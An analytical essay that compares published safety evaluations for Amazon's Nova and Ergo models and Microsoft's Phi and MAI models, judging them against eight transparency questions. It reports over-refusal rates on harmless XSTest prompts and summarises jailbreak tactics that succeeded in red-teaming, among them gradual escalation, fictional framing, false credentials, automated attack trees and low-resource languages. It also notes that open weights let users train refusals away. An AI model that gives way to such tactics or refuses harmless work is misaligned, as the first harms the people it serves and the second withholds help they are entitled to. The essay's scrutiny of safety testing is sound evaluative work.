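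This is the most important result in any of Amazon's Nova documents, and Amazon gave it a single paragraph. Krishna and colleagues did not report the size of the uplift, the participants' tasks and expertise, how long they worked or whether there was a control group. They also reported no tests of the new filters. They called the exercise both an uplift study and red teaming, which are different things. Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.2 was far smaller but much more informative, because Anthropic published estimates of the time saved.

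The finding is consistent with the uplift. The threshold requires that a model enable a non-expert to carry out a plan reliably, and a model can improve a plan without doing that. Without a figure, nobody outside Amazon and Nemesys can tell how far below the threshold the model was.

It is also unclear whether the study tested the model alone or the product with its safeguards. Amazon wrote that the results for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons confirmed "the effectiveness of our existing safety systems", which suggests that participants used a version with the safeguards on. If so, the study was closer to a safeguards evaluation, and the promised measurement of the model's maximum capabilities is missing for the risk where it is most needed.

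The radiological result is also hard to reconcile with the December service card, in which Amazon reported no indications of increased access for radiological threats or any of the others. Nemesys may not have finished by then, since Amazon said in the technical report that its assessments were continuing. But the framework requires evaluation before deployment, and Amazon did not date the study or the new filters. If Amazon added the filters after 2 December, customers were using the model without a protection that Amazon later thought it needed.

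#### Hacking and AI research

The finding on cyberattacks is easier to accept for Nova 2.0 Lite than it was for Premier. Nova 2.0 Lite solved four of the 40 Cybench puzzles without guidance, compared with one for each older model, and six with guidance, up from three. Amazon calls this a 7.5% uplift, which is correct in percentage points but understates the change, since the number solved quadrupled without guidance and doubled with it. Still, the gains were concentrated in puzzles rated easy or very easy, and a model that fails most of a public set of puzzles is unlikely to help someone find valuable new flaws in real software.

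Amazon's expert testers also used Hack The Box, a service that provides realistic computer networks to break into, including private challenges whose solutions the model could not have seen. They first let the model work alone, then gave it extra context where it had failed, and finally had a person work alongside it. A separate agent tried to write malware that modern defenses would miss. The only figure in Amazon's summary is a "marginal improvement (within 10% of human baseline)" in testing cloud security. This probably means the model improved human performance by less than 10%, but it could mean the model came within 10% of human performance, which would be much more serious. Amazon did not report how many people or networks were involved.

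Amazon also states the threshold inconsistently. In the framework, it applies to a model that helps a moderately skilled person. In the January evaluation, the one sentence that defines what the tests were for describes helping a non-expert instead, which is harder to do and so would let more capable models pass. The evaluation's conclusion returns to moderately skilled users, so the mistake probably made no difference to the finding.

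Amazon also tends to describe the model's failures as good behavior. In one puzzle, the model had to work out how many bytes a program used to store a list. It answered four when the correct answer was eight, and Amazon wrote that this "avoided completing the final flag extraction step". Elsewhere, the model couldn't turn an analysis into a working attack, and Amazon took this as a sign that its abilities "naturally align with legitimate security education". Safety findings depend on whether a model failed or held back. Failure is evidence of limited ability, which is reassuring about this model but not about its successor, while restraint would be evidence of good training, which an attacker might be able to undo.

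Nova 2.0 Lite again did poorly on RE-Bench, a test of AI research. On one task, it tried to repair a damaged model by copying over parts of the wrong size. On another, which restricted the operations it could use, it kept redesigning the model and never trained it. Through trial and error, it did find a valid way to speed up a training script. Amazon described these attempts but gave no scores.

METR agreed that the model was below the threshold and said it relied mainly on RE-Bench transcripts and standard benchmark scores that Amazon had supplied. Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out that Amazon's tests had badly underestimated the model. METR reviewed the company's evidence rather than testing the model independently, but that is probably enough for a model so far below the threshold.

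Amazon did not report whether it had followed METR's advice from the Premier evaluation to repeat tests with the filters off. The introduction lists "multi-agent stress tests" among the methods, but there are no results from the simulated research projects in which Premier had triggered flags in 56% of scenarios, so readers can't tell whether the next model behaved better or worse.

Amazon also wrote that external reviewers "concur that the model is safe for public release". METR's published statement covers only AI research, and Nemesys assessed only weapons. There is no record of an outside review of the hacking tests.

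#### The models that were not yet "generally available"

Nova 2 Lite was the cheap, fast model in the family, and Amazon marketed Nova 2 Pro as the most intelligent. According to the technical report, Amazon tested both in detail against the framework. The January paper covers only Lite, because Amazon publishes these evaluations as models become "generally available", its term for a full commercial release. People can therefore be using a limited or preview version of a more capable model before Amazon publishes any dangerous-capability scores for it. The same problem arose when Google labelled Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental".

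### The end of most of the Nova line

On 30 July, six months after the Lite evaluation, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that Amazon was phasing out Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas. Existing customers could still use them, but developing them was no longer a priority. Some staff called this "keep the lights on" mode.

Amazon moved its resources to Frontier Model Research, a group led by the roboticist Pieter Abbeel that was to build one competitive flagship model. Amazon had already closed its AGI Lab, which appears to be the San Francisco lab that the framework had listed among Amazon's investments in safety research.

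One of Amazon's two detailed evaluations thus describes a model that the company no longer promotes. The Amazon Nova Responsible AI team produced both evaluations, and a different group would build the new flagship under a different name. However, Amazon's framework applies to all the frontier models it develops, whichever group builds them.

### Ergo

Amazon (2026) introduced that flagship, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. It is a model for programming and for carrying out long tasks as an agent. *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that it uses 55 billion of them at a time and takes only text as input.

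Unlike Nova, Ergo has open weights. The license is Amazon's own, and Cornelißen describes it as generous but not open source. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, publicly invited people to fine-tune Ergo (train it further on their own data) and to modify it for commercial products.

The release came with a launch post, the text of the Amazon license, and a model card on Hugging Face, where developers share model files. The launch post has results from 12 benchmarks, comparisons of speed and cost, and demonstrations such as a chess game that Ergo programmed from a single prompt. A search found no evaluation of Ergo under the framework and no test of what it can do after users remove its safeguards.

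Such a test matters more for Ergo than for any Nova model, because a person who downloads Ergo can run it without Amazon's filters or monitoring and may be able to train away its refusals. Amazon judged Nova 2.0 Lite safe under a "mitigation stack" of refusal training, filters and monitoring. When Nemesys found the radiological uplift in Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon responded with better filters and more monitoring, which would not apply to a copy of Ergo on someone else's computer.

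To account for this, testers would have to train a version of Ergo to stop refusing and run the tests for weapons, hacking and AI research on it. They would then compare the results with the thresholds, giving no credit for protections that a user can remove. The framework already covers much of this, since a maximal capability evaluation is supposed to ignore safeguards. But the February 2025 version doesn't discuss releasing weights. In it, Amazon treats access to weights as a danger and promises security measures to stop malicious actors from obtaining them and bypassing the guardrails. Only one of the listed safeguards, training models to resist malicious fine-tuning, is designed for a model like Ergo, whose protections users can remove.

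Amazon would have difficulty arguing that Ergo isn't a frontier model, even though it trails the best closed models. Amazon calls Ergo a "frontier open-weights model" in its launch post, and it applied the framework even to Nova 2 Lite, which it sold for everyday work. Two of the framework's three thresholds also cover areas close to Ergo's strengths, because programming skill is useful for both hacking and AI research. On FrontierML, which Amazon lists under science and machine learning, Ergo scored 24.5, ahead of two leading closed models of the previous generation, Claude Opus 4.8 (16.9) and GPT-5.5 (6.4). The reassuring RE-Bench results for Nova 2.0 Lite are weak evidence about a model this much stronger.

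Amazon may still publish an evaluation of Ergo, in late January or February 2027 if it takes as long as it did with Nova. Amazon could still strengthen Nova's filters or withdraw the model if it discovered a problem late, but it cannot recall the copies of Ergo that people have already downloaded.

### The eight questions for Nova 2.0 Lite and Ergo

The answers for Nova 2.0 Lite draw on its technical report, service card and January evaluation. Those on training data also use what Amazon told Stanford researchers who score developers' transparency. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* records that Amazon acquired data by licensing it, crawling the web, generating it with AI and having people create or annotate it. "None found" for Ergo applies only to the first days after its release.

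| Question | Nova 2.0 Lite | Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| Out by release day? | Partly. Findings came at launch, and the evidence eight weeks later | Partly. A launch post and model card came out, but no safety evaluation was found |
| Training data and compute? | Partly. Amazon named broad types of data, with no compute figure in the service card or evaluation | None found for training data or total compute |
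| Dangerous-capability numbers? | Yes for benchmarks, but not for the size of the radiological uplift | None found |
| Threshold finding? | Yes. Below all three thresholds | None found |
| Safeguards tested? | Partly. Safe-response rates for general harms, but none for weapons or hacking | None found |
| Model's own conduct? | No results on deception or awareness of being tested | None found |
| Outside testers and access? | Yes for Nemesys and METR. METR's access is clear, Nemesys's is not | None found |
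| Failures reported? | Yes. The radiological uplift and several failed research tasks | None found |

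## What do the reports and cards for Microsoft's Phi models cover?

Microsoft's research division has been developing small language models called Phi since 2023. Like Amazon's Ergo, they have open weights. Phi-3-mini, released in April 2024, has 3.8 billion parameters and can run on a phone. The newest Phi model has 15 billion parameters, and Ergo has more than 70 times that number.

The researchers behind Phi wanted to show that better training data can make up for small size. Much of that data is synthetic, meaning other AI models wrote it. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues explain in *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) that earlier Phi models mostly learned to reproduce the abilities of a "teacher", OpenAI's GPT-4. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, beat its teacher on science and mathematics questions.

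Microsoft's documents on Phi are mainly research papers. They give more detail about how the team built each model than the leading labs' system cards do, but their safety sections are mostly about offensive or inappropriate content. A search found no evaluation by Microsoft of any Phi model's dangerous capabilities.

### The break-fix cycle

Microsoft's fullest account of safety work on Phi is from 2024. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, describe a "break-fix" cycle with five steps:

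1. *Collect safety data.* The team started with public collections of harmful requests and suitable answers, and had GPT-4 rewrite some of the answers.
2. *Train the model.* They mixed the safety data with ordinary training examples. The model first learned to imitate good answers, then learned from pairs of answers in which one was marked as better.
3. *Test it.* They ran automated safety tests on each version, checked that its general quality had not dropped, and chose the best candidates.
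4. *Red-team it.* Microsoft's AI Red Team, which worked independently of the people training the model, tried to get harmful answers from the candidates.
5. *Identify weaknesses and repeat.* The team used the results to decide what new training data the model needed, and began again.

The red team imagined two kinds of attacker. A "low-skilled" attacker asks for harmful content directly. An "intermediate" one disguises requests in simple codes, copies well-known jailbreaks from the internet, or starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates. The team used GPT-4 as the attacker in some of the longer conversations. The tests covered hate speech, sexual content, violence, bias, false claims about current events, and phishing and cybersecurity. Only the phishing and cybersecurity category comes close to the severe risks in the Seoul commitments, and the tests did not cover biological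 or chemical weapons.

Microsoft tested the models on a set of the red team's prompts before and after several rounds of the cycle, and harmful content fell by 75% on average. This probably overstates the improvement against new attacks, because the red team's findings had also shaped the training data. Prompts from people with no part in the cycle would have been a fairer test.

The team did use one such set, XSTest, which contains 200 prompts a model should refuse and 250 harmless ones it should answer.

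| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (the previous generation) | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79% | 12.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4% | 0.8% |
| Google's Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Meta's Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Phi-2 refused only three of the 200 harmful prompts, so the Phi-3 models did improve at refusing them. But they also refused many harmless requests. Haider and colleagues wrote that Llama 3 "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium. That wording favors their own model, because Phi-3-medium refused about five times as many harmless prompts as Llama 3.

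Microsoft disclosed more about Phi-3.5, which it announced in August 2024. A red team of fluent speakers tested one version, Phi-3.5-MoE, in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The model usually resisted direct requests and common jailbreaks, but role-playing over several turns led it to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages. In a separate automated test, the smaller Phi-3.5-mini refused 88% of malicious prompts in German but only 60% in Japanese, which the red team had not covered. These are specific failures of the kind covered by the eighth question.

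Phi compared well with much larger models of its time on ordinary harms. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, an outside safety test, Phi-3.5-MoE received a grade of "Very Good" and GPT-4o received "Good". However, the test simulates users with moderate knowledge at most, so the grade is weak evidence of how safe the model is against skilled attackers.

### What Microsoft discloses about training

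According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, Microsoft trained Phi-4 on 9.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 1,920 Nvidia H100 chips for 21 days. Outsiders can use these figures to estimate the training compute, which they can't do from the training sections of Anthropic's or OpenAI's system cards. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter for each token, gives about 8 × 10^23 operations, roughly a twelfth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

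Abdin and colleagues also dealt with benchmark contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into the training data and inflate a model's scores. They tested Phi-4 on American high-school mathematics contests held in November 2024, after they had finished collecting data. They acknowledged that Phi-4 sometimes invented a biography when asked about an unfamiliar name and that it had trouble with detailed formatting instructions.

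Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues' *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) covers a version of Phi-4 that Microsoft trained in 2025 to write out its reasoning before it answers. In the model card, Microsoft describes the additional training data as a mix of synthetic prompts and filtered web pages on mathematics, science and coding, plus some safety examples.

The newest Phi model that a search found is Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, which can interpret images as well as text and was released on 4 March 2026. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of tokens for each of the model's three training stages, lists the public datasets used, and explains how the team cleaned the data. For each dataset, someone spent five to ten minutes looking through samples and sorting them by quality. If the questions were good but some answers were wrong,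 the team had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini write new answers. The team excluded datasets with fundamentally flawed images and some with too many wrong answers.

Aneja and colleagues present the model as unusually economical, but one of their comparisons is easy to misread. They describe Phi-4, the new model's base, as having 400 billion "unique" tokens. Compute estimates should instead use the survey's figure of 9.8 trillion, which is the total number of tokens Phi-4 processed in training.

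The model card is less complete. Microsoft's *Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision-15B* (2026) gives the hardware and training time, 240 Nvidia B200 chips for four days. But it refers readers to a document named "RRRR_nnnn_Data Card for Foundation+Frontier Models" for details of the data, and doesn't link to it. The name looks like a placeholder left in by mistake. The technical report gives most of the missing details, but a customer who read only the card would learn little about where the data came from.

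### Two safety results in 2026

Microsoft published much less about safety testing for the 2026 model than it had for Phi-3. The card and the technical report contain the same two results, both from automated tests of whether the model followed content policies. The "defect rate" was 1.4% for text prompts and 4.5% for prompts with images.

Microsoft did not report how many prompts it used, how hard they were, which harms they covered or how other models did. It said that its automated red teaming also covered jailbreaks, copyrighted material and made-up information, but gave no separate result for any of these. In 2024, by contrast, it reported that Phi-3-medium produced at least slightly harmful content in 11% of automated jailbreak tests, compared with 11% to 16% for models from Google, Meta and Mistral. Neither of the 2026 documents mentions the AI Red Team.

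The result for images deserved more explanation. Images are this model's main addition to its predecessor, and the defect rate was about three times as high with them. With a breakdown, developers could have seen whether the problem was, say, violent pictures or harmful requests hidden in an image.

Microsoft also trained the model to help operate computers by reading a screen, finding the right button and choosing an action. Any web page such an agent opens could contain a prompt injection, but neither document includes a test of whether the model would follow one. Microsoft's launch post, *A small language model that combines high-resolution vision*, has only a general statement about safety and refers readers to the card and a technical blog for the rest.

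### Aion takes over from Phi in Microsoft's products

Microsoft has also used Phi commercially, building Phi-4-mini into its Edge browser and a version called Phi Silica into Windows. In November 2026, it replaced Phi-4-mini in Edge with Aion Instruct, an open-weight model with 2.3 billion parameters (Faisal, *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*, 2026). Aion is also due to replace Phi Silica in Windows, with general availability planned for late January 2027.

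Microsoft published a model card for Aion, which Local Model Watch's *「Aion-1.0-Instruct-2.3B」2.3Bのテキスト生成モデル* (2026) summarizes. Microsoft warns that the model may be vulnerable to adversarial attacks and lists three safety measures that need improvement. One is XPIA, Microsoft's abbreviation for a type of prompt injection. This warning is more useful than anything on the subject in the documents for the March Phi model. But the benchmark scores in the summary all measure performance. In the 13 November announcement, *Microsoft Aion Instruct*, Al-Joundi (2026) wrote that a technical report was "coming soon".

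### Does a small open model need dangerous-capability tests?

In 2024, Haider and colleagues argued that releasing Phi-3 would not meaningfully affect "marginal risk", the risk that a release adds to what already exists. They reasoned that larger, more advanced models and other information were already available.

The argument is also plausible for the 2026 model, which scored 54.3% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B, which anyone can also download, scored up to 72.2%, so someone who wanted technical help with a weapon would have little reason to choose Phi. A model that is unreliable on obscure facts would also be a poor guide to a dangerous laboratory procedure.

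Small models can still be capable, and Microsoft has advertised Phi on that basis. It described Phi-4-reasoning as competitive with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, about 48 times as many. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI asked outside experts to test whether the model could help with dangerous chemicals. Phi-4 beat GPT-4 on science questions the following year. That result makes it hard to argue that Phi-4 was obviously too weak to test, though it doesn't mean Phi-4 knew more about weapons, since exam questions can reward reasoning more than practical knowledge.

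The omission is more serious because Phi's weights are open. Microsoft tested Phi's safety with its refusals intact, but as with Ergo, users can try to train them away. They can also leave out Azure AI Content Safety, the content filter Microsoft recommends. Microsoft publishes code for fine-tuning the 2026 model, which helps legitimate developers and would also help an attacker. Neither of the attackers the red team imagined in 2024 retrained the model.

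A full uplift study would probably be excessive for a model of this size, but a few benchmarks would not be. Microsoft could run WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Amazon used for Nova, on a version of Phi trained not to refuse and on the rival open models it already uses for comparison. Microsoft currently gives no evidence for its claim about marginal risk, and it would have some if Phi scored no higher than those models. Neither of the 2026 documents mentions Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, so readers can't tell from them whether it applies to Phi.

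### The eight questions for Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B

| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Out by release day? | Almost certainly | Microsoft's launch post refers readers to the model card |
| Training data and compute? | Mostly | Named datasets, tokens for each stage, chips and training time, but no total number of operations |
| Dangerous-capability numbers? | No | No tests on weapons, cyberattacks or AI research |
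| Threshold finding? | No | No mention of any danger threshold |
| Safeguards tested? | Partly | Defect rates of 1.4% for text and 4.5% for images, with no separate result for jailbreaks |
| Model's own conduct? | No | Microsoft checked for made-up information, but reported nothing on deception or awareness of being tested |
| Outside testers and access? | No | Microsoft named none |
| Failures reported? | Partly | The model sometimes answers directly when it should reason first. On one mathematics test it scored 44.9% by default and 53.1% when forced to reason. Microsoft described no specific safety failure |

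## What did Microsoft disclose about its MAI models?

Microsoft's larger and more ambitious models come from a separate division, Microsoft AI (MAI). Microsoft announced an early one, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025 with very little documentation. The announcement included the number of chips used in training, about 15,000 Nvidia H100s, but no safety results.

In June 2026, Microsoft AI released the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 with a 109-page technical report. It has also published cards for other MAI models, including one that specializes in finding security flaws. These models are much more capable than Phi, so they are a better test of whether Microsoft follows its own safety framework.

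### What the framework requires

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, revised in February 2026, tracks five capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety. The original version covered help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy, which includes doing AI research. The revision added loss of control (a model's ability to undermine people's control over it) and harmful manipulation (its ability to distort beliefs or behavior at scale).

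The revision also tied the framework's scope to legislation, so Microsoft screens any model covered by the frontier-model rules in laws such as the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. It also screens models that it has fine-tuned using more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

The screening, called a leading indicator assessment, tests for dangerous abilities indirectly. Microsoft runs benchmarks of six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, software engineering and tool use, on the theory that a model needs these before it can do anything very dangerous. It uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, since easier ones would no longer separate strong models from weaker ones. Microsoft repeats the screening at several points in training, again before deployment, and then at least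 every six months.

A model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" gets a deeper assessment. The framework sets no qualifying score, so Microsoft has to judge which models meet that description. During the assessment, testers try to bring out everything the model can do, if necessary by fine-tuning it or connecting it to better tools. They also consider how much the model adds to what people can already get elsewhere, including from open-weight models. Qualified outsiders take part where Microsoft thinks the risk warrants it.

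Microsoft then rates the model low, medium, high or critical for each capability. The upper three levels are roughly as follows:

| Capability | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Some help to an expert with a known threat | Meaningful help to an expert with a new threat, or to someone with a scientific education with a known one | Meaningful help to an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or a much lower barrier for an unskilled person |
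| Cyberattacks | Automates parts of low-level attacks such as phishing | Meaningful help to a low-to-medium-skilled attacker with highly disruptive attacks | Helps an unskilled attacker exploit major flaws, or lets experts break into hardened targets |
| Autonomy | Does tasks worth a few hours of human work, with help on complex errors | Does tasks worth several days, or most coding at an expert's level | Fully automates AI research at a fraction of the cost |

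This scale is finer than Amazon's single threshold for each risk, but Microsoft has not yet set levels for loss of control or harmful manipulation. It wrote that it was still researching how to test for them, so it can currently rate only three of the five capabilities in a deeper assessment.

A model rated high or critical needs safeguards that reduce its risk to medium or low. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't achieve that.

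Besides listing documentation among its example safety measures, Microsoft firmly commits in the framework to sharing each model's capabilities and limitations, the relevant evaluations and "the model's risk classification" with the public. It may withhold details that are hazardous or commercially sensitive. A risk classification is a threshold finding, so Microsoft has promised to answer the fourth of the eight questions for any model within the framework's scope.

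### A thin card and a thick report

Microsoft offered MAI-Thinking-1 as a private preview on its cloud platform, and customers had to request access. Six fields of Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* contain only the sentence "The provider has not supplied this information," where the provider is Microsoft. These fields are training time, output formats, supported languages, additional assets, acceptable use policy and public data summary.

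Most of the card's other technical entries refer readers to the report. The card lists suitable uses, such as editing code and running tests, but no unsuitable ones, and it has no limitations section. Microsoft had said in Seoul that it would report both unsuitable uses and limitations.

Microsoft AI published a fuller card for a smaller programming model, which it released on the same day as MAI-Thinking-1 and had developed from a partly trained version of it. The *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026) has training dates, known limitations, terms of use and a link to a data summary, though it names three cybersecurity tests without giving scores. One likely reason for the difference is that European law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The programming model went on sale in the EU on its release day, while its card lists MAI-Thinking-1 as "Coming soon to the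 EU".

Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, is far more informative. The model is a mixture-of-experts, which means that it activates only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 34.7 billion out of 962 billion. Microsoft trained it on 30 trillion tokens from web pages, public code, books, academic papers and news, then on another 3.55 trillion in a stage that gave more weight to science, mathematics and programming. The main run used about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips.

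Much of Phi's training text came from other AI models. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI used no AI-generated text in the first stage of training and tried to remove such text from the pages it collected. It also avoided training the model to imitate other companies' models, a practice called distillation. Later stages drew partly on conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's consumer chatbot. Microsoft AI filtered out personal information and excluded users who had opted out. As with Phi, this is more detail than the leading labs give.

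Microsoft AI was also fairly candid about performance, writing that the model "does not lead the field". Hired evaluators compared its answers with those of two Claude models on 1,276 everyday tasks. They preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 49% to 45%, but preferred Claude Opus 4.6 to MAI-Thinking-1 by 52% to 43%, with the rest ties.

### Training the model when to refuse

The report explains the safety training step by step. Microsoft AI used harmful prompts, which the model should refuse at least in part, and "borderline" prompts, which touch on sensitive subjects but deserve a useful answer. Other AI models scored each answer on whether it complied with Microsoft's policies, refused or helped as it should have, and had the right tone.

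Microsoft AI used the scores in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Adding all the scores together could have given a harmful answer a high reward for being well written. Microsoft AI found that 87.8% of the answers that broke its policies still scored 3 or more with the model that rated general quality. It therefore gave any answer that broke a policy the minimum reward, regardless of its other scores.

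Microsoft AI compared MAI-Thinking-1 with Sonnet 4.6 in eight subject areas, checking how safely each model handled sensitive prompts and how often it helped with harmless ones. By Microsoft's account, MAI-Thinking-1 did better in five of the eight, with some of its largest gains on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The comparison concerns refusals, so it doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got past them.

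#### The jailbreak tests

For its main test of those refusals, Microsoft AI turned 2,500 harmful scenarios from contractors, its own red team and public test sets into about 9,500 jailbreak prompts of three types. "Foundational" attacks make one simple change to the request, such as wrapping it in a known jailbreak. "Compositional" attacks combine several changes or mix languages. "Adaptive" attacks continue over several turns or keep searching for wording that works. The table gives the attack success rates, so lower is better.

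| Type of attack | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational | 4.4% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Compositional | 17.6% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 15.0% |
| Adaptive | 26.8% | 32.3% | 25.1% | 26.4% |

More than a quarter of the adaptive attacks succeeded, but the leading labs' models did about as badly. This is the kind of result needed to answer the fifth question, and the comparison with those models makes it much more useful than the two unexplained defect rates Microsoft published for its March Phi model.

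The comparison may favor MAI-Thinking-1 because some of the test prompts came from three automated attack methods that Microsoft AI also used to produce training data. Microsoft AI also expanded both the training data and the safety evaluation after the red team found that fictional framing could draw out self-harm content. The rival models presumably had no such preparation for this test. OpenAI dealt with the same problem in its September system card by keeping one attacker out of training.

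On the other hand, the rivals' results include the effect of any safety filters that their providers run. Microsoft AI mentions such filters only for the other companies' models, which suggests that MAI-Thinking-1 was tested without them. If so, its refusals alone did about as well as the rivals' refusals and filters combined.

### What the red teams found

Microsoft AI's own red teamers, who included safety researchers and recruited outsiders, tested successive versions of the model in 15 rounds. They tried more than 2,170 scenarios in 25 policy categories. Each scenario had a goal, such as getting a certain kind of forbidden answer, and ran for five to ten turns so that the tester could keep pushing after a refusal.

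Six tactics accounted for most of the testers' successes. Testers escalated gradually from innocent requests, presented the request as fiction, or claimed a professional qualification. They also asked the model to expand or reformat a hedged answer, worked around how it handled users' ages, or invented official documents. Microsoft AI found it informative that different testers kept discovering these tactics independently. Blocking individual prompts would do little to prevent others from using the same tactics.

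After Microsoft AI retrained the model on these findings, the attack success rate in the highest-priority categories fell by about 22% overall. It fell by about 44% for jailbreaks, 43% for hate and fairness, 30% for child safety and 20% for mental health. These are relative changes, which are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 22% fall could be from 50% to 39%, or from 5% to 3.9%. Three of the four named categories improved by more than the overall figure, so some of the unnamed ones probably improved by less.

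Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside contractors then tested the model separately. The report calls this "independent red teaming", although the AI Red Team is part of Microsoft and the contractors are unnamed. According to the report, the model was vulnerable to Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which another AI model tries many versions of a request, drops the weak ones and refines the rest. The model also gave answers in Yoruba, Telugu, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Malay that it reliably refused to give in English. Microsoft AI added training data against both problems and acknowledged that less common languages still need work.

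The largest gap in Microsoft AI's internal red teaming is "agentic tool-use", which it left out along with images and other non-text inputs. Leaving out images makes sense because the model accepts only text. But the model card recommends MAI-Thinking-1 for reading code, editing files and running tests, and advertises that training used more than eight million practice environments. Neither of the report's red-teaming sections describes a test for prompt injection or for damage by a coding agent.

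The coverage of the model's own conduct is also narrow. Microsoft AI trained the model for honesty, which it defines as answering correctly when the model knows the answer and hedging when it doesn't. It penalized confident errors most and gave less credit for correct answers if the model hedged. This training is useful against made-up facts, but the safety chapters have no results on deception, sabotage or awareness of being tested.

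In September 2026, Microsoft AI opened a public consultation on a draft code of conduct for its models, which it announced in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). A code could give outsiders a standard for judging the models, but they would still need test results to know whether a model meets it.

### "Out of scope for this release"

In section 5.2 of the report, Microsoft AI writes that structured dangerous-capability and uplift evaluations "are out of scope for this release". It gives no reason there. The phrase "for this release" suggests that nobody ran such tests, but the sentence comes in a paragraph about the independent red teaming, so another team at Microsoft could have run them without publishing the results.

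Whether this is consistent with the framework depends first on whether the framework covered the model. Microsoft can plausibly argue that it did not, partly because MAI-Thinking-1 was not yet on sale in the EU. The model's main training also took about 7 × 10^24 operations by the rule of thumb used earlier for Phi-4, which is below the 10^25 at which the EU presumes systemic risk and the 10^26 threshold in California's law. This estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which Microsoft AI ran on as many as 4,864 chips at once, so the true total is higher.

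In the framework's opening pages, by contrast, Microsoft describes assessing its "most advanced AI models" for dangerous capabilities, without mentioning legal definitions. A reader would expect those models to include MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's flagship in-house language model.

If the framework did apply, Microsoft should have screened the model, and the result might have been close. SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, appears to meet the framework's criteria for a screening benchmark. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 52.8% on it, just behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.4% and less than six points behind the best score in Microsoft's table. It was much further behind on some other tests, including a test of work in a computer terminal, where it scored 46.0% against GPT-5.4's 75.1%. Microsoft could reasonably have concluded from these mixed results that no deeper assessment was necessary. If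 it had concluded that one was necessary, the framework would have required the kind of tests that Microsoft left out.

So Microsoft probably complied with the letter of its framework, but readers have to infer this from a compute estimate and the wording of a scope clause. Neither of the report's safety-testing chapters states that the model fell outside the framework or had passed the screening, though one sentence saying either would have been enough.

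The omission is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's voluntary commitments of July 2023. Microsoft (2023) promised to have independent outside experts red-team any "new and highly capable" model it trained, before release, including for dangerous capabilities. Outside contractors did test MAI-Thinking-1, but the report puts structured tests of dangerous capabilities out of scope. Microsoft could reply that the model was not "highly capable" in the sense it meant. It had also promised summaries of the results only to "key stakeholders", so the public might not have seen them.

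A search found no public explanation from Microsoft for leaving the tests out. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, published in September, describes safety work across the whole company. It mentions nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, and collaborations with government AI safety institutes. These figures show that Microsoft has an active review process, but they don't measure what information about pathogens MAI-Thinking-1 can provide.

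### The July card for a cybersecurity model

Microsoft AI came closer to the leaders' practice eight weeks later, on 27 July 2026, when it released MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. This is a version of its programming model fine-tuned to find and repair security flaws. It works inside a system codenamed MDASH, which uses more than 100 AI agents to scan companies' software, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*. Only approved customers can use the model.

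The most prominent score is for MDASH, a system that uses several models, rather than for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash alone. MDASH's score on CyberGym, which has more than 1,500 tasks involving real software flaws, rose from 88.4% to 95.95% after Microsoft replaced most of the system's models with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* reports that the system still passes the hardest cases to OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

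Microsoft AI's model card, *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), reports results for the model alone. The model scored 0.314 on CVEBench, a test of exploiting real flaws in web applications, and 0.651 on CRSBench, which covers the whole process of finding and fixing flaws. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can write working exploits, it scored zero in all three categories: operating-system kernels, ordinary programs and browsers.

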